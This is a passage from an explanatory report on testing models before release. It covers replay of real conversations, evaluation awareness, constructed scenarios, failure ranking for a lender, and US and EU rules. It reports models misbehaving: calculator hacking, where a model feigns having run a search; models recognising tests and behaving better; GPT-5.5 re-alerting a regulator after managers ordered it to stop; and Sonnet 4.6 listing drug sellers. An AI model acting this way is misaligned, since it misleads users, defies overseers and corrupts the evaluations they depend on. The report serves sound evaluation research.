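One case suggests that the researchers' audit can find new kinds of misbehaviour. In calculator hacking, which first appeared with GPT-5.1, a model uses its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search. The researchers later applied their audit to a replay of that release and found the behaviour. However, calculator hacking was fairly common, so the result is little evidence that the audit can find rare misbehaviour.

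### The replay environment and changed users

The forecast for calculator hacking was too low by a factor of 21, and it pointed the wrong way, since it predicted a steep fall and the rate tripled. Williams and colleagues divided such errors into two parts. Let $r(X)$ be the real rate for model $X$, and $r(X\to Y)$ the rate when $X$ replies to openings from conversations with $Y$. Then

$$\frac{r(5.4\to5.2)}{r(5.4)}=\underbrace{\frac{r(5.4\to5.4)}{r(5.4)}}_{\text{environment}}\times\underbrace{\frac{r(5.4\to5.2)}{r(5.4\to5.4)}}_{\text{users}} .$$

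The environment factor compares GPT-5.4 in replay with GPT-5.4 in use, on conversations from the same period, so a difference must come from how the replay runs the model and its tools. The users factor keeps the model and the replay system fixed and changes only the conversations, from those people had with GPT-5.2 to those they had with GPT-5.4. The effects of the two factors can partly cancel out.

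With a perfect environment, the largest error in any category would have been about 2.5. For calculator hacking, the environment must therefore account for a factor of at least 8. The researchers suspect the main cause was software that ran the model differently from the live product, and have since corrected the software.

This is encouraging, because engineers can repair a replay system but cannot sample next month's users. However, the figure of 2.5 comes from two similar chat models released a few months apart, and people might use a model with a major new ability quite differently. Misbehaviour rates often varied more while one model was in service than between successive models, which is a reason to replay the most recent conversations. A tester can calculate the two factors only after release, when conversations with the new model exist.

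Agents are harder to replay, because their tools depend on files and websites that keep changing, and an unreleased model with access to live systems could do real damage. Williams and colleagues used a language model to simulate the tool results for about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. A second model, acting as a judge, tried to tell real sessions from replayed ones. At first it mistook the replay for the real session 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, once the simulating model had access to the original session, the code as it was at the time, past tool results and read-only network services. A different judge might still notice cues that this one missed.

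Outside testers cannot access private conversations, but they can replay public ones. With 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, the average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for OpenAI's own recent data. Replaying the WildChat conversations correctly indicated which of two models would do better 63.9% of the time.

### Choosing between replay and construction

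The overall rate of a failure depends on how often each situation $s$ occurs and how often the model fails in it:

$$P(\text{failure})=\sum_s P(s)\,P(\text{failure}\mid s).$$

Replay samples situations in proportion to how often they occurred in the past, so it estimates the whole sum if people's use stays similar. It can also find faults nobody had thought of, as with calculator hacking. But situations that were rare in the past are rare in the sample. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a replay of one million, and OpenAI puts the practical limit at one in 200,000 messages. Even if a million replayed messages contain no failure, the $3/n$ bound allows up to three per million, or 300 a day on a service that sends 100 million replies a day.

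Testers can use a constructed scenario to estimate $P(\text{failure}\mid s)$ for one situation $s$, however rare. If a model falsifies a safety record in 20 out of 100 runs, it has a serious fault. But if the situation arises once in ten million conversations, the fault will appear in about one in 50 million. The test does not measure how often the situation arises. Testers can sometimes estimate this from similar cases in old conversations, but a tool that does not exist yet has no such cases, so somebody has to estimate the frequency without them.

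Williams and colleagues suggest combining the two by replaying risky conversations more often and correcting the result with weights, as in importance sampling. This method covers only situations that occur in past conversations. Constructed scenarios are still necessary to test for severe failures that depend on new tools or unusual events.

### Evaluation awareness

Either kind of test can mislead if the model recognises it as a test and behaves better than it would in use. Williams and colleagues looked for signs of this in GPT-5.2. They asked a separate copy of the model whether a transcript came from a test. They also used monitors to search the tested model's written reasoning for statements that it was in an alignment test (a test for unwanted behaviour) and for thoughts about how someone might check its work.

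| Sign | Real use | Replay | Alignment tests | Ability tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A copy calls it a test when asked | 5.4% | 5.1% | about 100% | 99–100% |
| The reasoning states that it is an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2% and 26.8% | 0% |
| The reasoning discusses possible checks | 0.12% | 0.08% | 62% and 76% | 0.8–29% |

By all three measures, replay is close to real use. The constructed tests are easy to recognise, often from features such as exam-style questions. Ahlqvist and colleagues point out that the reasoning gives a lower limit on awareness, because a model can recognise a test without writing that down, and that asking directly probably gives something close to an upper limit. The gap between the limits is wide, and the figures vary greatly from test to test. The 26.8% covers 15 tests, but nearly all of it comes from one test that supplied more than half of the transcripts.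 The rate was zero in eight of the others.

Anthropic tried to make Petri's constructed scenarios more believable by rewriting the seed instructions and adding a filter that sends implausible messages back to the auditor. Together, these changes reduced signs of test awareness in Claude models by a median of 47.3%. But they also tended to move the opportunity for misbehaviour later and surround it with routine material, so some models overlooked it. A low misbehaviour score can therefore mean that the model never noticed the opportunity.

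A stricter measure is how often a model judges a constructed transcript more realistic than a real one shown beside it. If the model could not tell them apart, the share would be 50%. For tests of coding agents, Anthropic raised this share from 4.6% to 32.8% by giving the auditor real system prompts, tool definitions and code. Ahlqvist and colleagues had a copy of the tested model criticise each of the auditor's messages before the auditor sent it. The share rose from 10% to 26% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, from 14% to 23% for Gemini 3.5 Flash, from 2% to 7% for Claude Opus 4.8 and from 1% to 6% for GPT-5.5. All four models could still usually tell which transcript was real.

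The more believable tests found different failures. Misbehaviour scores rose for the two Claude models and Gemini, and fell for GPT-5.5. In one scenario, the model worked as a shopping assistant on an illegal drug market. Sonnet 4.6 refused nine times when the system prompt said so and the user asked for a drug. When the system prompt resembled ordinary shop software and the user wrote like a normal customer, the model returned a ranked list of sellers and objected only a turn later.

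GPT-5.5's worst scores came mostly from drastic actions that nobody had requested. Acting as the monitoring system of a power station, it found signs of falsified emissions figures and alerted the regulator, then alerted it again after managers ordered it to stop. In the more believable version, it sent one authorised alert and left the decision to management. But in that version no emissions limit had been exceeded, nobody had told it to stop, and the plant manager was available.

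The improved tests were also longer and less blunt for every model, so the change in scores does not show how much evaluation awareness had distorted the earlier results. To measure that, a tester would have to keep the events of a scenario the same and change only the details that make it recognisable as a test.

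## Deciding what to do with the results

After testing, somebody has to decide which failures matter, what to change and whether to use the model at all. It is best to agree on the criteria before seeing the results. For example, if a lender decides in advance not to launch a credit model that breaks an expected relation in more than 2% of cases, it is less likely to accept a rate of 5% later.

### Ranking the failures

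Expected harm, which testers use to rank scenarios, can also rank failures if it takes account of how often the model fails and whether anyone notices the error in time. Suppose a situation arises $n$ times a year, the model fails in a share $p$ of these cases, and staff catch a share $q$ of the failures before acting on them. If a missed failure costs $c_m$ and a caught one costs $c_c$, the expected cost per year is

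$$C=np\left[(1-q)\,c_m+q\,c_c\right].$$

Here are three invented findings for a lender whose model decides 120,000 applications a year. Catching an error costs €40 of an employee's time.

| Finding | Cases a year | Share wrong | Share caught | Cost if missed | Expected cost a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra zero in the stated income | 1,200 | 80% | 95% | €600 | €65,000 |
| Blank repayment status | 600 | 50% | 0% | €600 | €180,000 |
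| Closure of a large local employer | 300 (3,000 once in ten years) | 40% | 0% | €5,000 | €600,000 |

The extra zero causes the most errors by far, but staff compare stated incomes with payslips and catch nearly all of them. Without that check, these errors would cost €576,000 a year.

The lender need not fix the problems in order of their average annual cost. It makes sense to block blank fields first, because that might take a programmer only an afternoon. An annual average can also be misleading for rare events. The employer's closure costs €600,000 a year on average but €6 million when it happens, a loss that a small lender might not survive.

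Many engineers score frequency, consequence and difficulty of detection from 1 to 10 and multiply the scores. This is quick, but a fatal failure with scores of 2, 10 and 2 gets 40, while a nuisance with scores of 5, 2 and 5 gets 50. Anyone who uses such scores should review the most severe failures separately, whatever their combined score.

For systems that can act by themselves, the ranking should account for what they are permitted to do. In November 2026, the OCC (2026), which supervises US national banks, advised its examiners that a simple rules-based program authorised to initiate transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with drafting. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) lists reversibility among the other factors a bank could consider. For example, a lender can reconsider a declined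 application the following week but may never recover a mistaken payment.

### Choosing a response

The easiest remedy is usually to limit the inputs the model accepts. Software can stop any application with a blank repayment status, or an income above the highest in the training data, and send it to an employee. Such rules are simple to explain and test, but if each rule checks only one input, they miss unfamiliar combinations. The software should not silently replace an excessive value with the nearest permitted one. If it passes 41°C to the electricity-demand model as 34°C, the forecast will look normal and the operator will not know anything is wrong.

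Rules can also act on the output. Hall and Burt call these model assertions, and give the example of checking for large prepayments when a model predicts that a wealthy customer is about to default. An assertion needs no retraining, so it can take effect quickly, but it covers only the failure its author had in mind. Employees may also override the model case by case. According to the *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, US banking guidance from 2011 that the federal deposit insurer (FDIC) later adopted, a high rate of overrides, or overrides that consistently improve on the model, often mean that the model needs revision.

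If the output moves in the wrong direction when an input changes, the engineer can constrain the model to move in the right one. Suppose a larger payment should never raise the predicted risk of default. While building a decision tree, the training program rejects any split that would give larger payments a higher risk, and it stops later splits from reversing the order. A model that adds up the outputs of such trees also satisfies the constraint. The relation then holds for every input, including those far from the training data, which testing alone could not establish.

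The constraint fixes only the direction of the response, so a model that ignores payments would satisfy it. Where the size of the response matters, the engineer can build in a trusted equation, as in the hybrid shipping models. A mistaken expectation also does more harm as a constraint than as a test. If a larger payment with an unchanged bill is a real sign of risk, the constraint would prevent the model from learning this relationship.

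Adding examples of the situation in which the model failed and retraining it is a good choice if those examples exist or are cheap to collect. Simulated examples can fill a gap, but the model also learns the simulator's assumptions. Retraining can also change outputs that were right before, so a new version might correct 60 errors and introduce 45 others. The FDIC's guidance recommends comparing both versions' forecasts with actual outcomes, and making further changes if the new version does no better.

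Some operators keep the model and add a safety margin to its output. If the demand forecast is 9% too low at 34°C, buying 10% more electricity than forecast just covers the shortfall, but the same margin may be too small at 41°C. The FDIC warns that adjustments that look cautious may not be. For instance, choosing an extreme value from a model's own distribution offers little protection if that distribution is wrong.

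The lender should not use a model if a failure would be severe, nobody would notice it in time and no other remedy works. The lender would then continue with an older model or human decisions, which also fail, so the tester should run the same scenarios on that alternative. The lender can also run the new model for several months without acting on its outputs. This tests it against real outcomes, but only in situations that occur during those months.

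### The price of turning cases away

Distance checks can identify the applications that least resemble the training data. Suppose the lender uses its model to decide 10,000 applications a month, and the tester sorts them by distance.

| Distance from the training data | Applications | Wrong decisions | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest 90% | 9,000 | 360 | 4% |
| Next 8% | 800 | 64 | 8% |
| Farthest 2% | 200 | 60 | 30% |
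| All | 10,000 | 484 | 4.8% |

If the lender automatically turns down the farthest 200 applicants, the error rate among the rest falls to 4.3%, but the total number of wrong decisions can rise. The model would have decided 140 of those 200 cases correctly and 60 wrongly. If 120 of the 200 applicants would have repaid their loans, turning them all down produces 120 wrong decisions instead of 60, and the total rises from 484 to 544. A lender that reports only the error rate on the cases the model decided would miss this increase.

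Referring these applicants to a person works better. Suppose a review costs €40, reviewers are wrong 6% of the time and each wrong decision costs €600.

| Policy | Model's errors | Reviewers' errors | Reviews | Monthly cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refer nobody | 484 | 0 | 0 | €290,400 |
| Refer the farthest 2% | 424 | 12 | 200 | €269,600 |
| Refer the farthest 10% | 360 | 60 | 1,000 | €292,000 |

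Referring the farthest 2% saves money, but referring the farthest 10% costs slightly more than referring nobody. A referral saves money on average if the model's error rate exceeds the reviewers' by more than $40/600$, or 6.7 percentage points, which here means a model error rate above 12.7%. The estimate of 30% for the farthest group comes from only 200 cases, but its 95% confidence interval, about 24% to 37%, is entirely above that threshold. A lender rarely learns whether the people it declined would have repaid, so to get figures like these it might have to approve a random sample of unusual applicants for a while.

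Even the broadest referral policy leaves 360 of the original 484 errors, because most applications, and therefore most errors, are close to the training data. If a large employer closes and the share of applications far from the training data rises from 2% to 30%, reviewers will get 3,000 cases a month instead of 200, so the lender also needs a plan for the backlog. People whose circumstances are rare in the data, such as recent immigrants, will be referred or refused more often, so the lender should compare referral and refusal rates between groups before adopting the rule.

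### Retesting with fresh scenarios

Rerunning the failed scenarios after a repair can overstate how much the model has improved. Suppose a model could meet 1,000 situations and fails in 100 of them. A tester tries 50 situations and finds five failures. The developers add those five cases to the training data, and the model then passes all 50 tests. Its score has risen from 90% to 100%, but if it learned only those five answers, it still fails in 95 of the 1,000 situations.

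The developers may instead have corrected a common cause and removed many of the other failures too. They can find out which happened by testing the model on 50 new scenarios, but not by retesting it on the original 50. If 95 failures remain, the model has less than a 0.5% chance of passing all 50 new scenarios.

Scenarios become a less reliable test when developers use them to choose between versions of a model, even if nobody trains on them. Suppose the developers build 20 versions that would each pass 90% of all possible scenarios, and keep the one that scores best on the same 50. If the versions fail independently, there is a 91% chance that the chosen version passes at least 48 of the 50, although it is no better than the others. Scenarios published online can also end up unintentionally in the training data of later language models.

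The tester can deal with this by giving the developers only some of the scenarios at the start and keeping the rest secret. Once the developers have seen a secret scenario, it joins their set and the tester has to replace it. Replacing scenarios is easier if the tester has a recipe for generating them instead of a fixed list. For example, "a hot public holiday on which one large customer is offline" can generate hundreds of different days for the demand model. Developers can eventually tune a model to a recipe too, so some scenarios should come from new incidents or from another author. The people who run the retest should have no stake in the result, as the FDIC recommends for validation in general.

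The old scenarios can still show whether a later change has undone a repair. Fresh scenarios may be easier or harder than the old ones, so the tester should run the unrepaired model on them too. If the unrepaired model passes 97% of the fresh scenarios, a score of 98% for the repaired model is little evidence of progress. Showing with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1% takes about 300 independent fresh cases without a failure.

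### What a report must contain

Hall's credit-default search is a good example of why detail matters. Because Hall published the code, a reader can check the grid of payments and avoid overinterpreting the plot. An outsider needs at least the following:

| Content | Why an outsider needs it |
|---|---|
| Model version, intended use and test dates | A retrained model may respond differently |
| Range and step size of each varied input, and the values of the fixed ones | A different range can reverse a ranking of the inputs |
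| Origin of the scenarios, and the number tried and dropped | The tester may have kept only easy or striking cases |
| Distance of each scenario from the training data, compared with held-out examples | The held-out score says little about distant cases |
| Expectations, tolerances and pass marks, with the date of each | An expectation written afterwards can fit any result |
| All failures, with their frequency, size and suspected cause | An average can conceal a severe failure |
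| Response to each failure, and results on fresh scenarios | A pass on the old scenarios may reflect training on them |
| Situations left untested, and the reasons | Readers may otherwise assume that the model passed there |

The list of untested situations is the easiest part to leave out, and probably the most useful to the person who decides. It should name specific gaps, such as "no applicants under 21, no month with unemployment above 9%, no cases with two missing fields". Under the FDIC's guidance, banks should tell users and senior managers when a lack of data has prevented necessary validation. The guidance also calls for a clear summary of the model's purpose, main limitations and key assumptions, because decision-makers often have a different background from model developers.

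### US banking guidance

The Federal Reserve and the OCC issued detailed guidance on model testing, SR 11-7, in April 2011. They told banks to use sensitivity analysis "where appropriate", making small changes to inputs and checking that the outputs stayed within an expected range. They also recommended varying several inputs at once to find unexpected interactions, and testing extreme values to find where a model stops working. They said managers should have a plan for using the results. They noted that banks might have to rely more on sensitivity analysis and comparison with benchmarks for purchased models whose code they could not inspect.

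On 17 April 2026 the agencies replaced this guidance with SR 26-2. The full text, in the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), does not mention sensitivity analysis, stress testing or extreme inputs. The tests it does name include:

- testing on data from outside the training sample or from another period
- comparing alternative assumptions and methods
- measures of interpretability
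- comparison with other models
- checking past forecasts against outcomes

The agencies expect SR 26-2 to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They will not criticise a bank for departing from it, but may still act if poor management of model risk leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. Generative and agentic AI are outside its scope, but a credit model made of decision trees is covered.

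The main argument for the change is that the old guidance wasted effort. KPMG's *From Compliance to Value* describes banks spending much of their validation capacity on models that posed little risk, and running sensitivity and stability tests as a formality. *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, an opinion article in American Banker, argues that SR 26-2 recognises that not using models also carries risk, and that AI is changing too rapidly for a fixed framework.

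Another opinion article, American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, says the 2011 guidance, SR 11-7, was a response to the models banks relied on before the 2008 financial crisis, which underestimated how closely losses would move together under extreme stress. It accepts that SR 11-7 was a poor fit for language models, but objects to removing the framework without replacing it. The software company MathWorks notes that examiners and auditors used to have a fairly detailed set of activities to check against, and that much of this detail has gone.

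The complaint about box-ticking is plausible, but it only supports dropping detailed tests for minor models. SR 26-2 already asks for more rigorous work on more consequential models, so the agencies could have kept the extreme-input tests for those. Several of the tests SR 26-2 names require recorded outcomes, which do not exist for situations that have never occurred. A bank could follow the new guidance closely without finding out what its credit model does with a blank repayment status.

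The agencies have begun to address the gap for generative and agentic AI. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the notice that accompanied SR 26-2, announced a planned request for information on banks' use of AI. The framework the OCC issued in November has a section on testing and suggests monitoring for rare events that could cause serious harm, but Morrison Foerster point out that it creates no new expectations or enforceable standards for banks. Pape (2026) reports in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* that attorneys general want Congress to take the opposite approach to the agencies that left agentic AI out of their guidance.

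### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act classes some systems as high-risk, including most models that assess people's creditworthiness. Article 9 requires developers to test these systems before they go on the market, against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that the developers have defined beforehand, and to consider the risks of reasonably foreseeable misuse. Article 15 requires the systems to be appropriately accurate and robust, and as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the systems or their surroundings. The technical documentation must include dated and signed test reports.

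These duties do not apply yet because an amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed them. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and access to essential services, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk AI built into regulated products. The Act has separate rules for the most capable general-purpose models. Developers who have released one since August 2025 have had to evaluate it, including by adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make it misbehave.

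The Act does not prescribe sensitivity analysis or any particular set of extreme inputs, and "appropriate" can be interpreted in many ways. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains that the duties were delayed partly so that companies would have the necessary standards and guidelines first. Those standards will largely determine how far outside the training data a developer has to test.
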